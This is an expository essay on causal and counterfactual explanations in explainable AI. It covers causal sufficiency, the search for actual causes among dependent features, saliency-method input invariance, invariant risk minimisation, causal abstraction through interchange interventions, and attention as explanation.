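A counterfactual explanation compares two values of X. It states that X = x rather than X = x′ explains the outcome, given the actual values of some other variables W. With those values of W, x must be strongly sufficient for the actual outcome along N, and x′ for a different outcome along the same N. The applicant with a salary of 75,000 could hear that she was rejected because she earned 75,000 rather than 85,000, given her deposit of 2,500 and provided that nobody interferes with her savings. (Beckers requires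 the total to exceed 225,000, so strictly she needs slightly more than 85,000.)

Both answers about Dana fit this definition. "No job rather than a job" explains her rejection if nobody interferes with ownership. "No job and no property rather than both" explains it without that proviso. Neither is better in Beckers's ordering, since one mentions fewer features and the other relies on fewer variables being left alone. (His Theorem 2 implies that the pair can't be a good counterfactual explanation, because unemployment alone would do. The proof overlooks this trade-off between X and N.)

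Beckers proves that the three kinds of sufficiency coincide when features are independent. Different versions of counterfactual dependence, which vary in what they hold fixed, also coincide in that case. In a two-layer model, no feature responds to a change in another, so the model can't represent the misunderstanding about savings.

Letting every feature respond can also make us miss a cause. In Beckers's hiring example, Billy rejects religious applicants, Cindy rejects applicants who aren't religious, and a candidate gets the job only if neither objects. A religious candidate wouldn't have got the job even if she weren't religious, so her religion fails the but-for test. Yet it led Billy to reject her, and Beckers argues that this is unfair. Halpern's definition also counts her religion as a cause, because we can hold Cindy's verdict at its actual value, as with the coupled pixels. If the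 features were independent and the final decision used only the two verdicts, religion wouldn't be a cause.

Another of his examples shows why we need to know what the outcome variable represents. People with savings over a million get a safe-deposit box, and all of them get loans. A classifier might learn to accept anyone who has a box. Beckers calls it absurd to advise an applicant to get one, because in his causal model the loan depends on salary and savings. But if the classifier makes the decision and accepts anyone with a box, the advice would work. It would fail only if a bank employee decides and the classifier just predicts the result.

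### Finding causes among dependent features

Strobel and colleagues combine a causal model of the features with a neural network that makes the decision. Every feature is a yes-or-no variable with its own equation, and the network calculates a score from all of them. They look for every actual cause of the decision under Halpern's 2015 definition.

To test a set of features as a cause, they reverse its values. Every other feature may either follow its equation or stay at its actual value, so each of n features has three possible roles. For 28 features, this gives 3²⁸, or about 23 trillion, combinations. Instead of testing them one by one, the algorithm tests large groups together:

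1. Choose a candidate set, starting with single features, and leave the roles of all the others undecided.
2. Calculate a lower and an upper bound for every feature, using the equations, and then for the network's score.
3. If the whole range of scores preserves the decision, discard the group. If the whole range changes it, the candidate is a cause.
4. Otherwise, choose an undecided feature and split the group in two. In one half the feature follows its equation, and in the other it keeps its actual value. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each half.

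The algorithm skips any candidate that contains a smaller cause, so all the causes it reports are minimal. In the default-risk example, the network gives one applicant a score of 0.66, where 0.5 or more means "high risk". She has no guarantor. Giving her one produces bounds of 0.35 and 0.83 on her score, which fall on either side of 0.5, so the algorithm splits the group on whether she has unsecured debts. In both halves the score stays at 0.5 or above, so the lack of a guarantor isn't a cause by itself.

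On randomly generated models, the algorithm completed every run with up to 28 features within the 180-second limit, with a median time of 34.5 seconds at 28 features. A third of the runs timed out at 30 features, and all did at 34. Testing every combination became too slow above 20 features, but wherever both methods finished, they found the same causes. An exact search of this kind is practical for a short application form but far too slow for the pixels of a photograph.

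Strobel and colleagues also measured the effect of ignoring dependence. They removed the links between features, searched for causes again, and checked the results against the original model. Only 5% of these causes failed to change the decision when the other features could change in response. A further 74% did change it but weren't minimal, like the pair of causes for Dana. Searching without the links turned up only a third of the true minimal causes.

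The case study by Strobel and colleagues concerns the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Officials re-examine a sample of households to find errors in past decisions about benefits. The researchers trained a network to predict which households had such errors, using twenty yes-or-no features. Ten come from the household's records, and the other ten follow from these under federal regulations. For example, "has an elderly or disabled member" is true exactly when "has an elderly member" or "has a disabled member" is true.

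The network flagged households with 11 distinct profiles. The median number of causes per profile was 23 with the rules in the model and 50 without them. Of the 1,118 causes found without the rules, only 166 exactly matched a cause found with them, and 167 (14.9%) were spurious, meaning that the decision stayed the same once the derived features were recalculated from the records.

This example strongly supports respecting dependence, because the features are linked by definition. Any household with an elderly member also has an elderly or disabled member. But the network takes all twenty features as separate inputs, so somebody could enter the contradictory combination. A "spurious" cause would then change the network's output, even though no real household could bring about that change.

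Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Their model leaves out deductions and state waivers, and their data cover only households that officials had already approved. Some of the causes include derived features such as "eligible", which nobody can change directly. The network was also a weak predictor, with an accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 60.3% for always giving the more common answer. This limits how much a household could learn from either search about real errors in its case, but it doesn't invalidate the comparison between the two.

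### When the causal model is wrong

All these methods need someone to supply a causal model. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of it. Karimi and colleagues assume that they know the equations, that the background conditions can be recovered from the features, and that no hidden factor affects several features at once. Strobel and colleagues take the model as given.

For the food programme, regulations supply the links. For Dana, the bank would have to infer them from its records, where everyone with a job owns property and nobody else does. At least three models fit these records equally well:

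| What links jobs and property | Actual cause of Dana's rejection |
|---|---|
| A job leads to property | no job |
| Property leads to a job | no property |
| A background factor, such as family wealth, determines both | no job and no property together |

If family wealth is responsible, advising Dana to find work will fail, because a job won't get her a property. More records of the same kind can't settle the question. The bank would need to know what happens when people gain a job for a reason unrelated to family wealth, such as a new factory opening.

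Advice that accounts for dependence must also get the size of the influence right, not only its direction. Suppose that the applicant in Karimi and colleagues' example saves 20% of any raise instead of 30%. A salary of 85,000 then increases her savings to only 27,000 and her total to 220,000, so the bank rejects her again. The advice that ignored dependence, a salary of 100,000, requires a larger raise but works even if she saves none of it. Ignoring dependence protects her because dependence works in her favour here, but it offers no such protection where dependence works against the person, as with the rice paddy.

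The form of an equation can matter as much as its numbers. In a second example from Strobel and colleagues, an applicant has a low income and high expenses, and her low income alone is a cause of her "high risk" label. If her features were independent, only pairs of them would be causes. Their equation is expenses = income ⊕ U, where ⊕ is "exclusive or". Her low income (0) and high expenses (1) imply that U is 1, so raising her income to 1 lowers her expenses to 0. The result depends on this drop, although Strobel and colleagues introduce the link by saying that high income can cause high expenses.

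If we replace ⊕ with an ordinary "or", a high income or some other factor is enough for high expenses. This new equation has the same causal graph and also fits the applicant. But now her expenses stay high when her income rises, so the label stays "high risk" and low income is no longer a cause by itself. The search is exact, but it can return the wrong causes if the equation is wrong.

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a method that uses only the causal graph to find advice that works with high probability. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) likewise distinguishes levels of causal knowledge. A bank that knows only part of the model could therefore still give useful advice, provided it states how likely the advice is to work.

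### Is all explanation causal?

Karimi (2026) goes further in *Position* and argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". He thinks researchers keep disagreeing about explanations because they neglect the standard that would settle the matter, the true causal model of the system. He lists six questions people ask about the data, the workings of a model and its individual decisions. He then presents two theorems, that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six and that it is necessary, because any different model gets at least one wrong.

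The theorems establish less than they seem to. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that agrees with the true causal model, and he assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the six questions. It follows immediately that a wrong model gets at least one question wrong, so the true model is necessary for answering all six. Someone who doubts that every good explanation is causal would reject the definition.

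Karimi denies that the result is a tautology. He compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the one with the lowest possible error rate, which researchers seldom have but always try to approach. The comparison is imperfect because we can tell when a classifier is getting closer to optimal by measuring its error rate, even without knowing the optimal classifier, but we can't measure how far an explanation is from the true causal model unless we can carry out some of the interventions it describes.

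Karimi assigns questions about bias in the environment to a causal model of the world, and questions about a network's workings to a causal model of the network. The obstacles he lists, such as hidden common causes and graphs that fit the same data, mainly affect the model of the world. Anyone who can run a program can find out what it does with a given input, so explaining its output doesn't require a model of the world, even if every explanation is causal.

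Karimi accepts that the amount of causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on its purpose, and that correlations may be enough for detecting patterns or biases. Beckers similarly distinguishes explaining a model's behaviour from guiding action. Changing features separately shows which entries made the program return its output. An engineer looking for a fault needs to know this, and so does an applicant who suspects that the bank used her sex in its decision. Letting features respond to one another shows what the program would return if someone took a particular action, which an applicant needs to know before she changes jobs.

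Suspected discrimination can raise both questions. If a bank leaves sex off its form but uses a feature that sex influences, changing the entries on the form would never identify sex as a cause. Tracing its effect requires a causal model of the applicants, as in Halpern and Pass's example of gender and salary.

The two answers also require different evidence. The bank can check that Dana's two entries are jointly responsible for the output by running its program on four forms. To tell her that finding a job would be enough, it needs evidence about how people in her town come to own property. It could give her both answers, with the second as a forecast: "We accept people who have a job and own property. If you find work and then buy a home, as most people here do, we expect to accept you."

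## Other meanings of invariance in explainable AI

The bank's two answers to Dana depend on different things staying the same. "We accept people who have a job and own property" stays true as long as the bank keeps its rule. The forecast also depends on the town's workers continuing to buy homes. Researchers who call an explanation or a classifier "invariant" may likewise mean any of at least four properties.

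| Property | What stays the same | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance of a decision | the classifier's decision | the features that an explanation leaves out |
| Input invariance | the explanation | the encoding of the inputs, if the network compensates |
| Invariance across environments | the relation between the features and the true outcome | the source of the data |
| Causal abstraction | the match between a network and a simpler model of it | values inside the network |

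Alice's abductive explanation has the first property, because the bank would reject any woman without property, whatever her job and address.

### Explanations that survive a change of units

Saliency methods score how much each feature, usually a pixel, matters to a network's output. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) proposes testing these methods for input invariance. The test is to shift all the inputs, adjust the network so that its outputs stay the same, and check whether the scores stay the same too.

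For example, suppose a freezer has an alarm that sounds when the score 2c + 10 is above 0, where c is the temperature in degrees Celsius. If the manufacturer switches to a sensor that reports kelvin, every reading rises by about 273. The score 2k − 536 compensates for this, so the alarm still sounds at the same temperatures. If the freezer breaks and warms to 20 °C, or 293 K, both formulas give a score of 50, but some saliency methods produce different results for the two formulas.

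| Method | Celsius | Kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| gradient | 2 | 2 |
| gradient × input | 2 × 20 = 40 | 2 × 293 = 586 |
| integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 2 × (20 − 0) = 40 | 2 × (293 − 0) = 586 |
| integrated gradients, baseline −18 °C | 2 × (20 + 18) = 76 | 2 × (293 − 255) = 76 |

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes with the input. Integrated gradients multiplies the input's distance from a chosen baseline by the average gradient between the two.

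The same compensation works in a neural network. A neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant called the bias. If we add m to every input and replace b with b − w·m in each first-layer neuron, the values of these neurons don't change, so nothing later in the network changes either.

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from pixel values between 0 and 1, then adjusted its biases to make a second network for values between −1 and 0. Both classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Gradient × input gave the two networks different scores, as did integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers. Raw gradients, Guided Backprop, PatternNet and PatternAttribution gave both networks the same scores. So did integrated gradients with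 a black image as its baseline, because the researchers defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which is 0 for the first network and −1 for the second.

The black baseline failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a chequered pattern to every image instead of a constant. A uniformly black image doesn't contain the pattern, so the checks appeared in the saliency map. They then based the shift on a hand-drawn cat. Attribution methods divide the output score among the pixels, and every one they tested except PatternAttribution showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. A person would notice the cat, but they worry that nobody would notice a similar manipulation in a model for audio or text.

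These failures come from the choice of baseline. In the freezer example, 40 is the difference between the scores at 20 °C and 0 °C, while 586 is the difference between the scores at 20 °C and absolute zero. Each number is correct for its baseline. Integrated gradients would pass every test of this kind if its users shifted the baseline along with the data, because the distance between the two would stay the same.

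Researchers still disagree about which baseline to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that every additive method compares the prediction with some reference point, even if its users don't state one. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several attempts to make integrated gradients less dependent on a single arbitrary baseline. One averages over baselines drawn from the data, which also solves the problem of shifts because these baselines move with the data. *FRInGe* itself chooses its reference point from the network's possible output distributions rather than from its inputs.

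Kelly and Chockler state a lemma that all their causal explanations are input invariant, provided the masking value shifts with the input. They reason that such an explanation depends only on the network's outputs for masked pictures, not on the pixel values. Integrated gradients would also be input invariant under the same condition, so the lemma gives causal explanations less of an advantage than it seems to.

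The condition also matters in practice, because Kelly and Chockler's experiments set every masked value to 0. If we mask the freezer's temperature this way, the result depends on the unit. At 0 °C the score is 10 and the alarm still sounds, so the single-context sufficient explanation is the empty set. At 0 K the score is −536 and the alarm does not sound, so the explanation is the temperature. The two explanations agree again if we mask with 273 K instead of 0 K.

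Abductive explanations don't need this condition because they consider every value that the other features could take. There is no masking value to choose, and changing the units only renames the values, so an explanation that guarantees a decision in this way is automatically input invariant. The reverse doesn't hold, since raw gradients are input invariant but guarantee nothing about the decision.

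### Relations that hold wherever the data come from

Both of these properties concern the classifier's output. Invariance across environments concerns the actual outcome the classifier is meant to predict, and is closer to Woodward's idea of a generalisation that holds under interventions. An environment is a set of conditions under which data are collected, such as one hospital, one year or one experiment.

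Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use this kind of invariance to look for causes. If we know all the direct causes of an outcome, the outcome's distribution given those causes stays the same when someone intervenes on other variables, or on the causes themselves, but not on the outcome. An incomplete set of causes may not have this property. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

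1. For each set of features, use it to predict the outcome in every environment.
2. Keep the set if the prediction errors have the same distribution in all the environments.
3. Report only the features that belong to every set kept.

For example, experiments that disabled various genes made the activity of one gene, YMR321C, more variable. But at any given level of activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the first gene behaved much the same with and without the interventions, so the second gene is a plausible cause of the first gene's activity. If all the environments are alike, many sets of variables may pass the test, and the method may report no causes, which is safer than reporting wrong ones.

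Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, extend the idea to features that a network must learn for itself, such as the shape of an animal in a photograph. If most cows are pictured in green pastures and most camels in deserts, a network can learn to tell the animals apart by the background, and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. But the share of cow pictures showing grass might be 80% in one country and 90% in another, and this variation is evidence that grass isn't a reliable sign of a cow.

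Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation Φ, a way of summarising the input, for which a single classifier w is the best possible one in every environment. In a numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The variance σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁ itself in both environments. From X₂ alone, it is 0.95 × X₂ in the first and 0.98 × X₂ in the second, so only X₁ has an invariant relation to Y. Invariant causal prediction would reject even X₁, because the size of the prediction errors changes with σ², whereas Arjovsky and colleagues require only the best prediction to stay the same.

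Searching for Φ and w together is difficult, so their practical version fixes w at 1 and minimises

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, and λ controls the weight of the second term, the penalty. The penalty measures whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly different from 1 would reduce the error in some environment. If Φ is 0.96 × X₂, for example, slightly smaller predictions would reduce the error in the first environment and slightly larger ones would reduce it in the second, so the penalty is positive.

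### A well-explained decision based on an unstable feature

An experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues also shows how invariance of a decision differs from invariance across environments. They labelled handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as 0 and the rest as 1, then reversed a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured most digits labelled 1 red and most digits labelled 0 green, but varied the proportion of exceptions between environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces this task to two yes-or-no features, whether the digit is below 5 and whether it is red. The probabilities in the experiment imply the following accuracies for two simple classifiers.

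| Environment | Uses only colour | Uses only the digit |
|---|---|---|
| first training set | 80% | 75% |
| second training set | 90% | 75% |
| test set | 10% | 75% |

Suppose the colour classifier gives a red 3 the label 1. The abductive explanation is that the digit is red. No abductive explanation could be better, since this one has only one feature and guarantees the decision whatever the digit is. But the relation between colour and the true label differs in each environment and reverses in the test set, where the classifier is wrong nine times out of ten.

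The explanation correctly describes what the classifier does, and it could help somebody discover the problem by revealing that the classifier uses colour. But it can't show that colour is unreliable. Showing that requires correctly labelled data from more than one environment.

The environments must also differ in the right way. Two random halves of one dataset would not help, because any relation that holds in one half should hold in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a linear relation that is invariant across enough sufficiently varied training environments is invariant across all valid ones. The number needed grows with the number of features. If the representation reduces ten features to five dimensions, the theorem requires more than seven environments. They have no such guarantee for nonlinear networks, although they report that two environments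 were often enough in their experiments.

*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) had less success with invariant risk minimisation on a different set of coloured digits, using the original code and two ways of dividing the data into environments. The method did no better than ordinary training in either case, while a classifier trained on grey digits worked perfectly. This result may reflect the data more than the method. Each label had two colours in training, and if the labels shared no colours, colour predicted the label perfectly in every training environment, so the training data contained no evidence that colour was unreliable.

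### Swapping values inside a network

Causal abstraction concerns what happens inside the network, whereas the first three properties treat the network as a black box or concern data from outside it. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the model's variables have the same effects as interventions on the corresponding parts of the network.

Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers perfectly. The network has three hidden units, L1, L2 and L3, between its inputs and its output. Our hypothesis is that it first adds the first two numbers to get S, then adds the third, and that L3 stores S. To test this, we use an interchange intervention, which copies a value from one run of the network into another:

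1. Run the simple model on [1, 3, 5]. It computes S = 4 and a total of 9.
2. Run it on [4, 5, 6]. It computes S = 9 and a total of 15.
3. Return to the first run and set S to 9. The total becomes 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Run the network on the same two inputs, copy the value of L3 from the second run into the first, and see whether the output is 14.

If the output is 14, we have some evidence that L3 stores S. Suppose a different network stores the sum of the *last* two numbers in L3 and the first number in L1. It also adds perfectly, but copying L3 gives 1 + (5 + 6) = 12, so the hypothesis is false for this network.

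A single swap may not distinguish the two networks. If the second input were [4, 5, 8], for example, both would output 14 after the swap. The hypothesis is established only if the network and the model give the same output after the swap for every pair of inputs. When the outputs match for only some pairs, researchers report the share of swaps that give the predicted output, which they call interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues (2022) found that a network can perform its task perfectly and still score below 100% on this measure.

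Researchers also have to guess which part of the network to test. Three hidden units form only seven non-empty groups, but a large network has far too many groups to test. They narrow the search with other tools, such as saliency methods, and may miss a structure that exists. Alternatively, they can train a network to give the right outputs after swaps, which encourages it to adopt the simple model's structure.

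### Components that are hard to change separately

Before drawing conclusions from a change inside a network, we need to know that we changed only what we meant to. *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) argues that this is impossible for attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each part of a text contributes at a certain stage of the computation. Researchers often display these weights as explanations of a network's output.

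Two studies from 2019 had already cast doubt on this practice. Jain and Wallace found that they could sometimes scramble the attention weights, or replace them with very different ones, without changing the output. Serrano and Smith set many of the weights to zero, in some cases more than 90%, and the decision often stayed the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that some of the tasks were so easy that attention made no difference. They also objected that the network could not have learned the new weights together with its other layers. When they required the weights to be learned this way, they could change them much less without changing the output.

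Grimsley and colleagues use Woodward's account to argue that attention can't provide causal explanations. An intervention must be "surgical", which means that it changes one variable while the other relevant variables stay fixed. Attention weights depend on the earlier layers of the network, so they think nobody can change the weights surgically. They recommend that researchers look for non-causal explanations instead.

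This conclusion is too strong. A researcher can overwrite the attention weights during a run and leave the earlier layers at the values they have already computed. Part of Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint was that the experimenters *had* held the rest of the network fixed. Grimsley and colleagues also deny that a surgical intervention can explain how one variable affects another when all the paths between them pass through other variables. By this standard, Suzy's throw couldn't explain why the bottle shattered, because it acts only through her rock hitting the bottle. Woodward's conditions allow such intermediate steps.

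A weaker form of the objection still applies. Suppose an addition network stores the third number in L1 and the sum of the first two in both L2 and L3, then outputs L1 plus the average of L2 and L3. If we copy only L3 from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5], the output is 5 + (4 + 9)/2 = 11.5. This result wrongly suggests that the network doesn't compute the sum, because no input could make L2 and L3 differ. Copying both units gives the expected 14. The dispute about dependent features therefore also applies to units inside networks, and the remedy here is to treat units that always change together as a single variable.

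### Explanations in words

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses interchange interventions to train a system that explains classifiers in English. These classifiers combine pictures and text, for example to decide whether a meme is offensive. The classifier's encoder turns the meme into a list of numbers, and its final part turns those numbers into a label.

CAuSE passes the encoder's numbers to a small language model, GPT-2, which writes the explanation. During training, a further component converts the language model's word scores back into a list of numbers, and a copy of the classifier's final part uses them to predict the label. The training has four aims:

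- The language model should write explanations like those that people wrote for similar examples.
- The copy should predict the same label as the original.
- The copy's weights should be close to the original's.
- The copy and the original should give the same output after the same interchange intervention, which swaps a random 20% of their neurons at each step.

The original classifier doesn't change during training. Afterwards, users need only its encoder and the part of CAuSE that writes explanations.

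Bandyopadhyay and colleagues tested CAuSE on three datasets: offensive memes, questions about pictures, and pairs of a picture and a sentence that the picture may support or contradict. They report that it was more faithful to the classifiers than other methods, by a measure they adapted for pictures with text. Adding the swaps and weight matching to the training also gave better results in most cases than training the copy only to predict the same labels.

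They also prove that the explaining system is a causal abstraction of the classifier, but the theorem assumes that the copy has become identical to the original and relies on a lemma that the trained language components return the encoder's numbers unchanged. It isn't surprising that the two systems respond alike to interventions under these conditions. The theorem doesn't show that the English sentence is true, because the copy receives the language model's scores for every word in its vocabulary, added up over the whole explanation, and can get information from them that the chosen words don't express. The language model also learns its wording from people's explanations of the right answer, not of the classifier's behaviour. The measurements of faithfulness are therefore better evidence for the explanations than the theorem is.

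### When one property implies another

If a simple model matches a network on every input and after every relevant swap, it has the same abductive explanations as the network, because the two always give the same output. These explanations may be much easier to compute from the simple model. Causal abstraction can therefore help establish which decisions stay the same, provided the match is exact. A network that agrees with the model on 95% of swaps might disagree on the case that somebody wants explained.

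Even the full set of a network's abductive explanations doesn't reveal how it works inside. The two addition networks return the same total for every input, so they have the same abductive explanations, although they add the numbers in a different order. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) proposed an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires an attribution method to give the same result for any two networks whose outputs always agree. Abductive explanations satisfy this axiom, while interchange interventions violate it by design. The axiom is reasonable when the goal is to explain outputs, but not when the goal is to modify the network.

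Invariance across environments is independent of the other three. The colour classifier's explanations guarantee its decisions and stay the same when the pixels are encoded differently. Interchange interventions could also confirm that a hidden unit stores the colour and that the output depends on nothing else. All of this would be true in both the training sets, where the classifier is usually right, and the test set, where it is usually wrong.
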